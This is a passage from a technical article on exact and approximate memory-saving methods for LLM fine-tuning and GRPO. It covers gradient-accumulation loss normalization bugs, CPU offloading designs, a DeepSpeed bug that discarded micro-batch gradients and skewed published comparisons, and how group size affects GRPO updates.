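where $N_k$ is the number of tokens in micro-batch $k$. This equals the full-batch mean whenever all the $N_k$ are the same, but otherwise it generally doesn't.

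Suppose one micro-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. The mean of means is (2.0 + 1.0)/2 = 1.5, but the true token mean is (10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0)/100 = 1.1. The gradient has the same problem, because each token in the short micro-batch has a weight of 1/20 and each token in the long one has a weight of 1/180, when both should be 1/100. Adam divides by the gradient's typical size, which would mostly cancel an error that made all the weights too large by the same factor, but can't cancel a ninefold difference between tokens in the same update.

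The mistake is understandable. In an old Hugging Face forum thread, *Gradient accumulation averages over gradient*, a user asks why the library averages over micro-batches when accumulation should mean adding. The answer is that the loss is usually already an average over the samples in a batch, so averaging again is the natural extension. This is correct when every micro-batch averages over the same number of terms. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) attribute the bug to code for pretraining, which packs text so that every micro-batch has the same number of tokens. Response lengths vary in fine-tuning, and they find that the bug affects almost every step.

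### How developers found and fixed it

Daniel and Michael Han (2024), who develop the low-memory fine-tuning library Unsloth, tested gradient accumulation in *Bugs in LLM Training*. They kept the effective batch at 16 sequences and varied the micro-batch size between 1 and 16. The training loss was higher with more accumulation steps. Other researchers had already found that accumulating in FP32 made no difference, which counted against the popular explanation that rounding was the cause. When the Hans removed the division by token count, the loss curves matched, so the error was in the denominator. They credit someone they name only as Zhaofeng with noticing the problem in 2021, and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in October 2024.

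They also compared the trained low-rank adapters with those from a full-batch run. The distance between the two sets of weights grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of accumulation steps increased. They attribute 0.0068 to rounding, so the wrong denominator had a much larger effect on the weights than the order of additions.

The proof that the faulty version always gives a higher loss assumes that every sequence has the same total loss regardless of length, which makes the mean loss per token higher in short sequences. Without that assumption, the faulty loss can also be too low. If the 10 tokens in the example had a mean loss of 1.0 and the 90 tokens a mean loss of 2.0, the mean of means would still be 1.5, but the true mean would be 1.9.

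Unsloth released its fix on October 15, 2024. A day later, Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) announced one for the Transformers library, starting with the most popular models. The fix is to sum the token losses in each micro-batch and divide by the total number of tokens across all the micro-batches in an update. In supervised training, the software needs this total in advance, so it must load all the micro-batches before processing the first. muellerzr (2024), a member of the Transformers team, describes the change in *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability*. In a small test with a 135-million-parameter model after the change, two micro-batches of four matched a batch of eight to about five decimal places.

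The same error occurs between GPUs. If each GPU divides by its own token count and the gradients are then averaged, tokens on a GPU with short responses get too much weight. To correct this, the GPUs have to exchange token counts. Each one then divides its summed loss by the total $N$ and multiplies by the number of GPUs, which cancels the later averaging. muellerzr recommends this for exact results but notes that the extra communication takes time and that the results are already close without it.

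Limozin and colleagues report that verl fixed the averaging bug in November 2025, but that OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory still had it in April 2026. They submitted a fix to OpenRLHF. In their supervised runs, the bug lowered the average benchmark score by less than one point, far less than a separate DeepSpeed bug that dropped all micro-batches but the first when the optimizer ran on the CPU. They also had to patch the averaging bug in the reinforcement-learning parts of two published methods, LUFFY and ReLIFT.

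Users can still reintroduce the bug in a corrected library by writing a custom loss function. According to Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, the documentation for the current Transformers trainer, the function has to accept the total token count as an argument. Otherwise the trainer divides the loss by the number of accumulation steps, and a custom loss that averages over its own tokens becomes a mean of means again. The count also has to match the tokens the loss uses. For example, the trainer leaves out the first token of a sequence because it has no prediction to score.

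### Equal weight for examples or for tokens

In a Hacker News thread also titled *Bugs in LLM Training*, one commenter calls the old behavior "a feature" because it gives every example equal weight, while the fix gives every token equal weight. Equal weight per example is a reasonable objective when short answers matter as much as long ones, because a token mean would let the long ones dominate.

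But the faulty code gives examples equal weight only if each micro-batch contains one example. Suppose a batch has four sequences, of 10, 90, 50 and 50 tokens, split into two micro-batches of two. If the 10- and 90-token sequences share a micro-batch, both micro-batches have 100 tokens, and the result is the correct token mean. If the 10-token sequence is paired with a 50-token one instead, each token in that micro-batch has weight 1/120, and each token in the other has weight 1/280. The objective then depends on how many sequences fit on the GPU and how the data loader groups them.

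Another commenter replies that the corrected loss maximizes the probability of the data, while the faulty one in effect raises some probabilities to arbitrary powers. This is a good argument for the token mean in supervised training, but it doesn't rule out deliberately choosing other weights, and GRPO doesn't maximize the probability of its data. Daniel Han makes a more widely applicable argument in the thread, that accumulation should weight all tokens equally because the full batch does. Someone who prefers equal weight per example can average the loss over each example's tokens, then divide the sum of these averages by the number of examples in the full batch, which gives the same objective for every micro-batch size.

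Even the correct token mean doesn't weight all tokens equally over a whole run. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026), a study of speech models, points out that a token's coefficient is larger in a batch with fewer tokens. If one batch has 1,000 tokens and another has 10,000, the coefficients differ by a factor of ten. Dividing by a fixed constant removes this difference. However, the full-batch run also weights tokens unequally, so an exact memory saving should reproduce the difference.

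### Which count GRPO needs

In GRPO, the choice of denominator is part of the algorithm. DeepSeek's rule averages per response, while a later variant called DAPO averages over all tokens. A third common rule, from the variant Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, which Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* sets to roughly the maximum response length. Let $R$ be the number of responses in the full batch, $n_i$ the length of response $i$, $N$ the total number of tokens, and $C$ the constant.

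| Rule | What each token's term is divided by | What the software must know about the full batch |
|---|---|---|
| Average per response (original GRPO) | $R\,n_i$ | number of responses |
| Average over all tokens (DAPO) | $N$ | number of tokens |
| Division by a constant (Dr. GRPO) | $R\,C$ | number of responses |

The first rule also requires the full length of each response, which matters only if a method splits responses into chunks. Averaging over micro-batches works for the first and third rules if every micro-batch contains the same number of responses. It fails if the software fills micro-batches up to a token limit, because a long response alone in one micro-batch would then get as much weight as ten short ones together in another.

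The token mean is the most fragile of these rules. Take the earlier group with one correct response (advantage 1.73) and three wrong ones (advantage −0.58 each), and suppose that the correct one has 100 tokens and each wrong one 1,000. If each micro-batch averages over its own tokens, the weight of a single token depends on the split:

| Split | Token in the correct response | Token in wrong response 1 | Token in wrong responses 2 and 3 |
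|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0.00056 | −0.00019 | −0.00019 |
| Correct with wrong 1, wrong 2 with wrong 3 | 0.00079 | −0.00026 | −0.00014 |
| One response at a time | 0.00433 | −0.00014 | −0.00014 |

In the second row, three equally wrong responses of equal length get different weights because of the other responses in their micro-batches. In the last row, DAPO's rule has become the original GRPO rule. In the full batch, the correct response as a whole had about a third of the weight of a wrong one, and now it has three times as much. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, warns that accumulation can flip the balance between short and long responses in this way.

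Libraries differ in how they normalize the loss under gradient accumulation. Unsloth's documentation lists one loss type, "dapo", that divides by the tokens in the whole accumulated batch, and another, "bnpo", that divides only by those in the local batch, so results can vary with the local batch size. A recipe in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* selects "dapo" but includes a warning that the loss is aggregated over the batch and "not over the accumulated batch". The warning may date from an older version of the code. A user can test which divisor the installed version uses.

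NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* describes a design that makes the mistake harder to make. The programmer labels each loss function as token-level or sequence-level, and the library counts the tokens or sequences in the full batch and passes the total to every micro-batch. The documentation includes a short test that computes a loss once for the whole batch and once in two parts, then checks that the results agree. The totals are easy to get in reinforcement learning because all the responses exist before the first training pass starts.

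Fireworks AI's hosted training service adds up raw gradients and divides the sum by a count just before the optimizer step. The company warns users not to divide in their own loss function as well. By default, the count includes only tokens with a nonzero gradient. Taken literally, this excludes groups in which all responses got the same reward. If half the tokens in a batch belong to such groups, the other half get twice the weight they would have if all tokens were counted. This weighting doesn't depend on the micro-batch size, so accumulation stays exact, but it is another way two runs "with token averaging" can differ.

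One agent rollout can produce several training samples, which complicates the counting. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a training framework for agents, gives an example in which rollout A has two samples, B has three and C has one. Averaging over the six samples gives B half the total weight, although it is only one of three rollouts. The framework's developers argue that the number of samples should not affect the gradient, because that number often depends on accidents such as how the software converts text back into tokens. They consider the token mean sound in theory but found that it could make training unstable when many long responses had negative advantages. They prefer to average over all the tokens in each rollout and then over rollouts. This requires the number of rollouts and the total token count of each, even when a rollout's samples are in different micro-batches.

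A wrong denominator is also harder to notice in GRPO than in supervised training, where the Hans could see the loss curves separate. With one update per batch and no penalty term, every ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is 1, so the average loss of a response is $-A_i$, however good the model is. Under the original rule, these values always add up to zero. Comparing gradients is a better test than comparing losses.

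### A case where accumulation changed the result

One recent experiment appears to contradict the identity. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict later stages of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by simple rules. The networks apply the same block of layers many times to refine an internal state. They kept the effective batch at 8,192 examples and processed it whole, in two parts or in four. With four parts, accuracy on test cases unlike the training data fell from 63.16% to 37.71%, and the average length of the gradient before clipping rose from 0.38 to 65.46.

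The models have 13.6 million parameters and learn to solve puzzles from correct solutions. They are not language models, and the training is not reinforcement learning. The drop is probably too large to be chance, since other configurations in the paper varied by about three points or less between random seeds. The paper concludes that the physical batch size is "an optimization parameter in its own right", but it doesn't test a mechanism that would explain why.

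According to its appendix, the software clips gradients after accumulation, which rules out clipping each micro-batch separately as the cause. Forgetting to divide by four is also an incomplete explanation. It would make the first gradient four times too long, not 170 times, although a run that had gone off course could produce larger gradients later. The model's memory is a more plausible cause. The model works on each example for up to 16 steps and stores its internal state between them. If the accumulation loop passes this state from one micro-batch to the next, the four micro-batches could be successive steps on the same 2,048 examples instead of 8,192 different ones. The identity would then not apply, because the two runs would use different data.

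That explanation is a guess, but it would be easy to check. One could compute the gradient twice from the same weights, examples, stored states and random numbers, once for the whole batch and once in four parts. If the two results agree up to rounding, the cause lies in what happens between updates. Otherwise, the accumulation code is not computing the full-batch gradient.

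## Offloading to CPU memory or disk

Offloading can also reduce the fixed 112 GB that gradient accumulation leaves on the GPU. It moves data to the computer's main memory (CPU memory) or to a disk, where space is much cheaper. Yang and Wen (2026), in *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU*, note that a consumer computer can have up to 256 GB of main memory, while an RTX 5090, a top consumer GPU, has 32 GB.

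### One step of ZeRO-Offload

The best-known design is *ZeRO-Offload* (Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2021), which is part of DeepSpeed, an open-source training library from Microsoft. It splits the work between GPU and CPU according to how much computation each part of a training step needs. The forward and backward passes do arithmetic for every weight and every token, so they have to stay on the GPU. Adam does only a few operations per weight, however large the batch is, so a CPU can handle it. The connection between CPU and GPU is slow, so the design also sends as little data as possible across it. The 16-bit weights stay on the GPU, while the gradients, the master weights and Adam's two averages go to CPU memory. For 7 billion parameters, this puts 14 GB on the GPU and 98 GB in CPU memory.

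A step starts with an ordinary forward pass. During the backward pass, the GPU sends each gradient to the CPU soon after computing it and frees the space. The CPU waits for the last gradient because clipping depends on the combined norm of all the gradients. It then runs Adam on the FP32 master weights, rounds the new weights to 16 bits and copies them to the GPU. The next forward pass, or in GRPO the next round of sampling, can begin only after this copy finishes.

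With this design, Ren and colleagues could train a model with 13 billion parameters on a 32 GB GPU, where ordinary PyTorch training ran out of memory above 1.4 billion. However, offloading slows training. *ZenFlow* (Lan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it increased the time per step from 0.5 to 7 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on four A100 GPUs. The GPUs were idle while Adam ran on the CPU for 4.6 seconds and the weights took another 0.5 seconds to return. Gradient accumulation reduces the relative slowdown because the CPU runs Adam once per batch instead of once per micro-batch. A deadline may still force a shorter run, but offloading does not introduce errors into the updates.

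### Why the last bits can still change

Copying preserves every bit, so if the GPU fetched Adam's averages, did the update and sent the results back, the run would be bitwise identical to one without offloading. ZeRO-Offload does the update on the CPU instead. This is also exact, because the CPU applies the same formula to the same numbers, but the results may not be bitwise identical because a CPU can round differently from a GPU.

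One reason is the fused multiply-add, an instruction that computes $ab+c$ and rounds only once. Separate instructions round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and computes 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The product is 1.0201, which rounds to 1.02, so separate instructions give 0. The fused instruction gives 0.0001. Ren and colleagues wrote their CPU version of Adam with fused instructions. Their version also multiplies by precomputed correction factors where the textbook formula divides. Whether the GPU version does the same depends on the library and the compiler.

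The effect on a single step is small. Neighboring BF16 numbers are 65,536 times as far apart as FP32 numbers of the same magnitude, so changing the last bit of a master weight changes its BF16 copy about once in 65,536 cases. Even if all 7 billion master weights changed in the last bit, only about 107,000 BF16 weights would differ. Those differences can still change a sampled token later in the run.

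Ren and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 100,000 steps and report that the loss curves with and without ZeRO-Offload overlapped exactly. A plotted curve is too coarse to show whether the results matched bit for bit, but the overlap makes a large error in the version they tested unlikely.

### Weights, activations and disks

Later designs also move the 16-bit weights off the GPU. According to a 2021 DeepSpeed announcement, ZeRO-3 Offload can train a model with over 40 billion parameters on one 32 GB GPU, given 1.5 TB of CPU memory. Yang and Wen's SlideFormer keeps only a small window of layers on the GPU. It also moves checkpointed layer inputs to CPU memory and fetches each one before rerunning its layer. These transfers do not change any of the values moved.

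SlideFormer saves time by running Adam during the backward pass. When the GPU finishes a layer, the CPU updates that layer while the GPU works on the one before it. In a test with a 14-billion-parameter model, an RTX 4090 and 32 sequences per batch, the backward pass took 340 milliseconds per layer. Sending the layer's gradients and updating its weights took 220 milliseconds, so the GPU didn't have to wait. With 16 sequences, the backward pass took 170 milliseconds and the transfer and update took 197, so the overlap was incomplete.

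Like other methods that update weights during the backward pass, the design as described doesn't allow clipping gradients by their overall norm or accumulating them over micro-batches. It is therefore exact only if the reference run doesn't use norm clipping, because removing clipping changes the algorithm.

SlideFormer can also keep Adam's averages and the saved layer inputs on an NVMe drive, a fast solid-state disk. Using such techniques, Yang and Wen report fine-tuning models with more than 123 billion parameters on a single 24 GB GPU. A disk returns the same bits as main memory, only more slowly. At 7 GB per second, reading the 56 GB of Adam's averages for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 8 seconds, and writing them back takes at least another 8 seconds. Yang and Wen keep the weights off the disk because the GPU would have to wait for them.

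Paged optimizers keep Adam's averages in memory that the CPU and GPU share, and the GPU's driver moves blocks of it to the CPU side only when the GPU runs out of space. The GPU still does the update, so paging by itself changes no values. However, people often combine paging with 8-bit averages, which do change the update.

### Applying gradients one step late

Ren and colleagues also offer an option called delayed parameter update, which keeps the GPU busy while the CPU runs Adam. The GPU starts the next batch with the old weights instead of waiting for the new ones. Let $\theta_i$ be the weights that the GPU uses at step $i$, $g_i$ the gradient it computes with them, and $u(g)$ the change that Adam makes when it receives gradient $g$. The ordinary rule and the delayed rule are

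$$\theta_{i+1}=\theta_i-u(g_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\theta_{i+1}=\theta_i-u(g_{i-1})$$

The delayed rule applies each gradient to weights that have changed since the GPU computed it. The method is approximate because its result differs from that of the reference run even in exact arithmetic.

The delayed rule can overshoot a minimum. For example, a single weight $w$ with loss $w^2/2$ has gradient $w$. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5, starting from 8, the ordinary rule moves the weight to 4, 2 and 1, approaching the minimum at 0. The delayed rule has no gradient to apply at first, so the weight stays at 8. It then goes to 4, 0 and −2, because the last step uses the gradient from when the weight was 4. For this loss, the ordinary rule converges with any learning rate below 2, but the delayed rule needs one below 1. Fine-tuning usually takes much smaller steps, so the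 gradient changes less between steps.

Ren and colleagues turn on the delay only after 40 steps, because gradients change fastest at the start. In their GPT-2 test, the loss fell slightly more slowly with the delay between steps 2,000 and 5,000, then matched the loss without it. When they fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to answer questions about a text, it reached an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answers) of 92.8 both with and without the delay. With small micro-batches, the delay increased training speed by 12% to 59%.

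These tests used fixed texts. In GRPO, the GPU samples responses next, so with the delay, it would sample them from weights that lack the latest update. If the training engine computes gradients with the same old weights, each gradient is on-policy for those weights, but the CPU then applies it to newer ones. The BERT and GPT-2 results don't show how much this matters.

### Deferring the smaller gradients

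ZenFlow, the system that Lan and colleagues built on DeepSpeed, delays some gradients for longer but others not at all. It ranks the columns of each weight matrix by the size of their gradients. By default, the GPU updates the top 1% at every step, and the CPU collects the other gradients for $S=4$ steps before using them. Call the two groups of weights $\theta^{\text{fast}}$ and $\theta^{\text{slow}}$. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the published rule is

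$$\theta^{\text{fast}}_{t+1}=\theta^{\text{fast}}_t-\eta\,g^{\text{fast}}_t$$

$$\theta^{\text{slow}}_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\theta^{\text{slow}}_t-\dfrac{\eta}{S}\displaystyle\sum_{i=t-S+1}^{t}g^{\text{slow}}_i & \text{if } S \text{ divides } t\\[2ex]\theta^{\text{slow}}_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

ZenFlow uses every gradient, but the slow weights don't move as they would in the reference run. Suppose every gradient is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. After four steps, a fast weight has moved by 0.4 and a slow one by 0.1, because the rule averages the four slow gradients. Adam wouldn't remove this imbalance, because with steady gradients each update moves a weight by about the learning rate, and the slow weights get a quarter as many updates. In effect, ZenFlow trains 99% of the columns with four times the batch size and the same learning rate.

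The delay may also be longer than the rule implies. The CPU has two gradient buffers, and while it fills one during the current four steps, it uses the other to update the slow weights in the background. The GPU therefore might not receive the result of one round until during or after the next.

Lan and colleagues also derive a bound on how quickly the average squared gradient shrinks over $T$ steps of plain gradient descent. The bound is $\sqrt{1+\rho S}$ times the bound for ordinary training, where $\rho$ is the slow weights' share of the squared gradient. They set $\rho$ to 0.1, which gives a factor of 1.18. Using ordinary updates for the first 5% of the run reduces the factor to 1.13.

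This value of $\rho$ looks too low. It matches a measurement on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, in which the largest 1% of individual gradients made up about 90% of the total. But ZenFlow selects whole columns, which also contain small gradients. In the paper's test of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with AdamW, a variant of Adam, the top 1% of columns held 67.7% of the total, which gives $\rho=0.323$ and a factor of 1.51.

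The benchmark results look better than this bound suggests. With eight worked examples in the prompt, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 70.8% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, after fine-tuning with ZenFlow and 68.4% after fine-tuning with ZeRO-Offload. With five examples, the scores were 63.4% and 63.7%. On four language-understanding tasks, the same model averaged 92.9% with ZenFlow and 91.8% with a variant that discarded the deferred gradients, so these tasks are not a sensitive test of how well ZenFlow handles those gradients. Waiting 16 steps instead of 4 to apply the deferred gradients reduced accuracy by about two percentage points over three passes through the data. All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning.

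ZenFlow was 3.6 to 5 times as fast as earlier offloading systems. Lan and colleagues also state that repeated runs with the same settings produce bit-for-bit identical results, because ZenFlow fixes the order of updates in advance. Those results can still differ from the reference run's.

### Updating early and undoing mistakes

*SuperOffload* (Lian, Ruwase and colleagues, 2025) reduces waiting time while keeping training exact. It targets NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one package, connected at 900 GB per second. With such a fast link, a large part of the remaining delay comes from two checks that need all the gradients. One tests whether any value has overflowed or become invalid, in which case the software should skip the update. The other compares the overall gradient norm with the clipping threshold.

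In a stable run, both checks usually pass. SuperOffload therefore runs Adam on each group of gradients as it arrives, before the checks finish. The CPU completes them while the GPU does the next forward pass. If a check fails, the software restores the earlier state, then either skips the update or repeats it with clipped gradients.

For example, suppose the clipping threshold is 1 and the gradient has two parts, 3 and 4. The CPU updates the first weight with 3 before the second part arrives. The full gradient's norm is 5, so clipping should reduce the parts to 0.6 and 0.8. SuperOffload undoes the update, applies the clipped values, and has to repeat the forward pass with the corrected weights. The method is exact because nothing computed from the wrong weights remains. Restoring saved copies would recover every bit of the earlier state, while reversing Adam's arithmetic could leave rounding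 errors.

Lian and colleagues trained a model with about 175 billion parameters for 80,000 steps on 16 of these chips. Rollbacks were frequent in the first 1,000 steps, but only 93 occurred after that, each taking about two seconds. The loss fell as expected, which shows that training was stable. They did not compare it with an ordinary run, so the loss curve can't show that the updates were the same. The argument for exactness depends on the method's design. In a separate speed test with 5 billion parameters, speculation increased throughput by 45%.

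Frequent clipping would make SuperOffload slower but wouldn't change its updates. In GRPO, the GPU would be sampling while the CPU finished its checks, so after a failed check the software would also have to discard any tokens the model had already generated.

### A bug that ignored most of each batch

The most serious error with a documented effect on published results came from ordinary synchronous offloading, which is exact by design. In April 2026, Limozin and colleagues described a bug that a code change had introduced into DeepSpeed in September 2024. The software copied the gradient to CPU memory after the first micro-batch. It added the gradients of later micro-batches to a total on the GPU but never copied that total, so Adam on the CPU used only the first micro-batch's gradient.

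With $K$ micro-batches of equal size, Adam should receive the first expression below, but it received the second:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}g_k\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{K}\,g_1$$

If $K=8$, seven-eighths of every batch had no effect on the weights. The run could still look normal, because Adam largely cancels the constant factor $1/K$. The weights moved by the usual amounts and the loss fell, but each update was as noisy as one from a batch one-eighth the size.

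The bug affected runs that combined an offloaded optimizer, more than one micro-batch, and stage 1 or 2 of ZeRO, DeepSpeed's scheme for dividing data among GPUs. Users of TRL, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory could therefore have encountered it, since all three can run on DeepSpeed.

To measure the effect of the bugs, Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They trained it in OpenRLHF with and without the optimizer bug and the averaging bug described under gradient accumulation, three times each with different seeds. They also trained it in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed. The average in the table covers five mathematics tests and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. AIME 2024, one of the five, is a competition for school students.

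| Supervised run | Average score (± standard deviation) | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF, both bugs | 48.3 ± 0.8 | 25.8 | 43.8 |
| OpenRLHF, averaging fixed | 49.1 ± 0.9 | 28.7 | 44.0 |
| OpenRLHF, optimizer fixed | 53.4 ± 0.4 | 35.1 | 49.4 |
| OpenRLHF, both fixed | 54.0 ± 0.2 | 34.9 | 49.8 |
| verl | 53.8 ± 0.1 | 33.6 | 50.2 |

Fixing the optimizer raised the average score by about five points whether or not the averaging bug was present, far more than the variation between seeds. Fixing the averaging bug added 0.8 points on its own and 0.6 after the optimizer fix. These gains are close to the variation between seeds, so three runs per setting can't establish their size precisely. The corrected OpenRLHF and verl agree, so it is unlikely that another large bug remained in either.

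### How the bug weakened published comparisons

Many developers train reasoning models in two stages, first on written solutions and then with reinforcement learning. Several recent papers propose mixed-policy methods, which combine the two kinds of training, and report that these methods beat the two-stage approach. LUFFY is one of them. Its developers trained the supervised baseline in OpenRLHF with an offloaded optimizer, so the bug lowered the baseline's score. They trained LUFFY itself in verl, which didn't have the bug. Because the bug affected only the baseline, it made LUFFY look better by comparison.

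The evidence is less direct for the other four methods that Limozin and colleagues examined. Prefix-RFT took its baselines from the LUFFY paper, so it has the same problem. ReLIFT used LLaMA-Factory, but its settings haven't been released. HPT doesn't describe its supervised set-up in detail. Limozin and colleagues assume that the bug was present in both ReLIFT and HPT. SRFT's baseline was weak for a different reason, as its learning rate was ten times lower and its batch twice as large. With those settings, Limozin and colleagues got an average of 48.3 in verl, compared with 53.8 with their own.

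They then repeated the two-stage approach without the bugs. On six mathematics tests, supervised training alone scored 52.2, and 500 steps of GRPO raised this to 57.0. The best published mixed-policy result was SRFT's 53.2. On three tests outside mathematics, SRFT remained ahead of the two-stage approach, with 62.5 against 59.9.

In their comparison, Limozin and colleagues reran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each, and took the other scores from the papers. Their LUFFY run scored 46.3, but its developers had reported 50.1, so the two set-ups weren't fully equivalent. The claim that the two-stage approach needs less computation applies only to a version with 50 GRPO steps and a higher learning rate, which scored 55.6. They estimated that this version took $3.6\times10^{19}$ operations, compared with $6.7\times10^{19}$ for LUFFY. Extending the estimate to 500 steps gives about $14\times10^{19}$,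 roughly twice LUFFY's total. A mixed-policy method might also improve a model that has first had correct supervised training, but none of the papers tested this.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was much larger. The two-stage approach averaged 43.7 on five mathematics tests, while the best mixed-policy method scored 21.5. Earlier papers had used a simplified prompt for this model because it seemed unable to follow the full one. After correct supervised training, it followed the full prompt without difficulty. Limozin and colleagues suggest that the problem came from insufficient training rather than a limitation of the model. Some of the mixed-policy scores come from papers that used the simplified prompt, which makes the size of the gap harder to interpret.

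The bug could also affect comparisons between offloading methods. Lan and colleagues compared ZenFlow with ZeRO-Offload in DeepSpeed 0.16.2, which was released after the faulty change and before the fix. If those runs used several micro-batches per update, the baseline would have lost gradients too. But the accuracy tests usually used a batch size of only 8, which may not have required several micro-batches.

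### What the bug would do in GRPO

Limozin and colleagues measured the loss in supervised training and in reinforcement learning that started from the damaged model. GRPO began with a lower reward after the faulty supervised stage and ended with a lower score. But they ran GRPO in verl, so the five-point difference doesn't measure the faulty optimizer's effect when it runs during reinforcement learning.

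Suppose each micro-batch holds one response from the earlier group, which has one correct response and three wrong ones. The update then only makes the correct response more probable, or one wrong response less probable, depending on which comes first. GRPO is supposed to combine all four effects. If the order is random, the surviving gradient still points in the right direction on average, but with more noise. If the software sorts responses by length, the first micro-batch always contains the shortest or the longest ones, so the update is also biased. In either case, the run has already spent compute generating responses it doesn't use.

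### The fix and a test that would have caught the bug

The fix moves one function call so that DeepSpeed copies the accumulated gradient to the CPU after every micro-batch. Limozin and colleagues confirmed that the loss and gradient norms then matched those of verl and those of OpenRLHF with the optimizer on the GPU. DeepSpeed has merged the fix.

The gradient norm was the clearest warning sign. It was far too low with the optimizer bug, though the averaging bug did not affect it. Its absolute value is hard to interpret because the reported norm also depends on the number of machines. Comparing one update with offloading on and off, from the same weights and batch, would have exposed the difference. The loss on that first batch would not have, because the GPU computes it before Adam changes the weights.

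A developer can also test for the bug without a second set-up. The developer runs one update with two micro-batches, saves the new weights and restores the original state, then repeats the update with the second micro-batch replaced by a different text of the same length. If both updates produce the same weights, the second micro-batch isn't reaching the optimizer. The test needs at least two micro-batches because the faulty code gives the correct result with only one.

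## Batch, group and length changes forced by limited memory

A run that uses only exact methods can still differ from the reference run in its schedule. Checkpointing and offloading slow the run, so it makes fewer updates before a deadline. If the run still doesn't fit in memory, developers usually use smaller batches, sample fewer responses per prompt, lower the token limit for responses, or make several updates from each set of responses.

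In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) trained five models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on one A40, a GPU with 48 GB of memory, with a 24-hour limit on training. They used GRPO with eight responses per prompt "to fit within the A40's memory", capped responses at 3,584 tokens, and trained low-rank adapters because they considered full training infeasible. They note that a model may get fewer than 300 updates in that time, which works out to at least about five minutes per update.

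Limited memory alone didn't force all of these changes. At 16 bytes per parameter, full training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model takes 24 GB, half of the card's memory, so checkpointing and offloading might have made room for the rest. Memory constrains the group size even less. After sampling a response, the software needs to keep little more than the token IDs and the reward, and 64 responses of 3,584 tokens take up less than 1 MB. It can sample a group in several rounds, compute the advantages after the last one, and accumulate the gradient over micro-batches. Peak memory then depends on how many responses it processes at once, not on the group size.

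Larger groups take more time. If 16 responses per prompt took twice as long as eight, Khan and colleagues would have completed fewer than 150 updates. A developer with little memory therefore often has to choose between larger groups and more updates.

### Groups that give no gradient

Suppose a checking program marks each response right (1) or wrong (0), and the model answers a certain prompt correctly with probability $p$. The $G$ responses are independent draws, so they are all correct with probability $p^G$ and all wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. In both cases every advantage is zero, so

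$$P(\text{no gradient})=p^G+(1-p)^G$$

If each response is independently correct with probability $p=0.2$, the chance that every response in a group is wrong is 41% with four responses, 17% with eight and 3% with 16. For a harder prompt with $p=0.05$, the chance is 66% with eight responses and 44% with 16.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that records how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. At these solve rates, 59% of groups would give no gradient at $G=4$, 44% at $G=8$ and 32% at $G=16$. About 11% of the problems were solved in all 64 attempts or in none, so larger groups would help little with them. These percentages describe one fixed model and would change during training.

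With a fixed number of responses, smaller groups cover more prompts, so they don't necessarily reduce how much the model learns from a batch. At $p=0.2$, an average of 9.4 groups give a gradient when 64 responses are split into 16 groups of four, compared with 3.9 when they are split into four groups of 16. But the comparison within a group of four is rougher because it includes fewer responses.

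### Noisier advantages and a different average update

GRPO uses the group's mean reward as its baseline, which estimates the model's average reward on the prompt. If the model answers correctly with probability $p$, the standard error of this mean over $G$ responses is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/G}$. At $p=0.2$, the standard error is 0.2 with four responses, as large as $p$ itself, and 0.1 with 16. In a group of four, a correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 if the other three are wrong, 1 if one of them is also correct, and 0.58 if two are. In a very large group at $p=0.2$, it would always get about 2.

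*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that, as expected, the training objective of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fluctuated most at a group size of $G=2$ and less at 4 and 8. It suggests reducing the fluctuation with a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model. In full fine-tuning, that penalty requires another copy of the weights in memory.

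Group size also affects the average update. For a group with $k$ correct responses, Bay and Yearick show that the first on-policy gradient, with equal weight per response, is

$$g=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of the correct and the wrong responses. Averaged over all possible groups, the factor in front is $p(1-p)$ for groups of two and approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for very large groups. Compare a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time with one that it solves half the time. In very large groups, the hard prompt has 44% of the weight of the other. In groups of two, it has only 19%. Adam can cancel a factor common to all prompts, but it can't restore this balance.

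In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) defend groups of two by arguing that GRPO mainly contrasts good responses with bad ones, and that a pair is enough for an unbiased contrast. This is correct for the direction $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$. But their derivation also gives different average advantages for pairs and large groups, so using smaller groups changes how easy and hard prompts are weighted as well as adding noise.

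### What happens when researchers vary the group size

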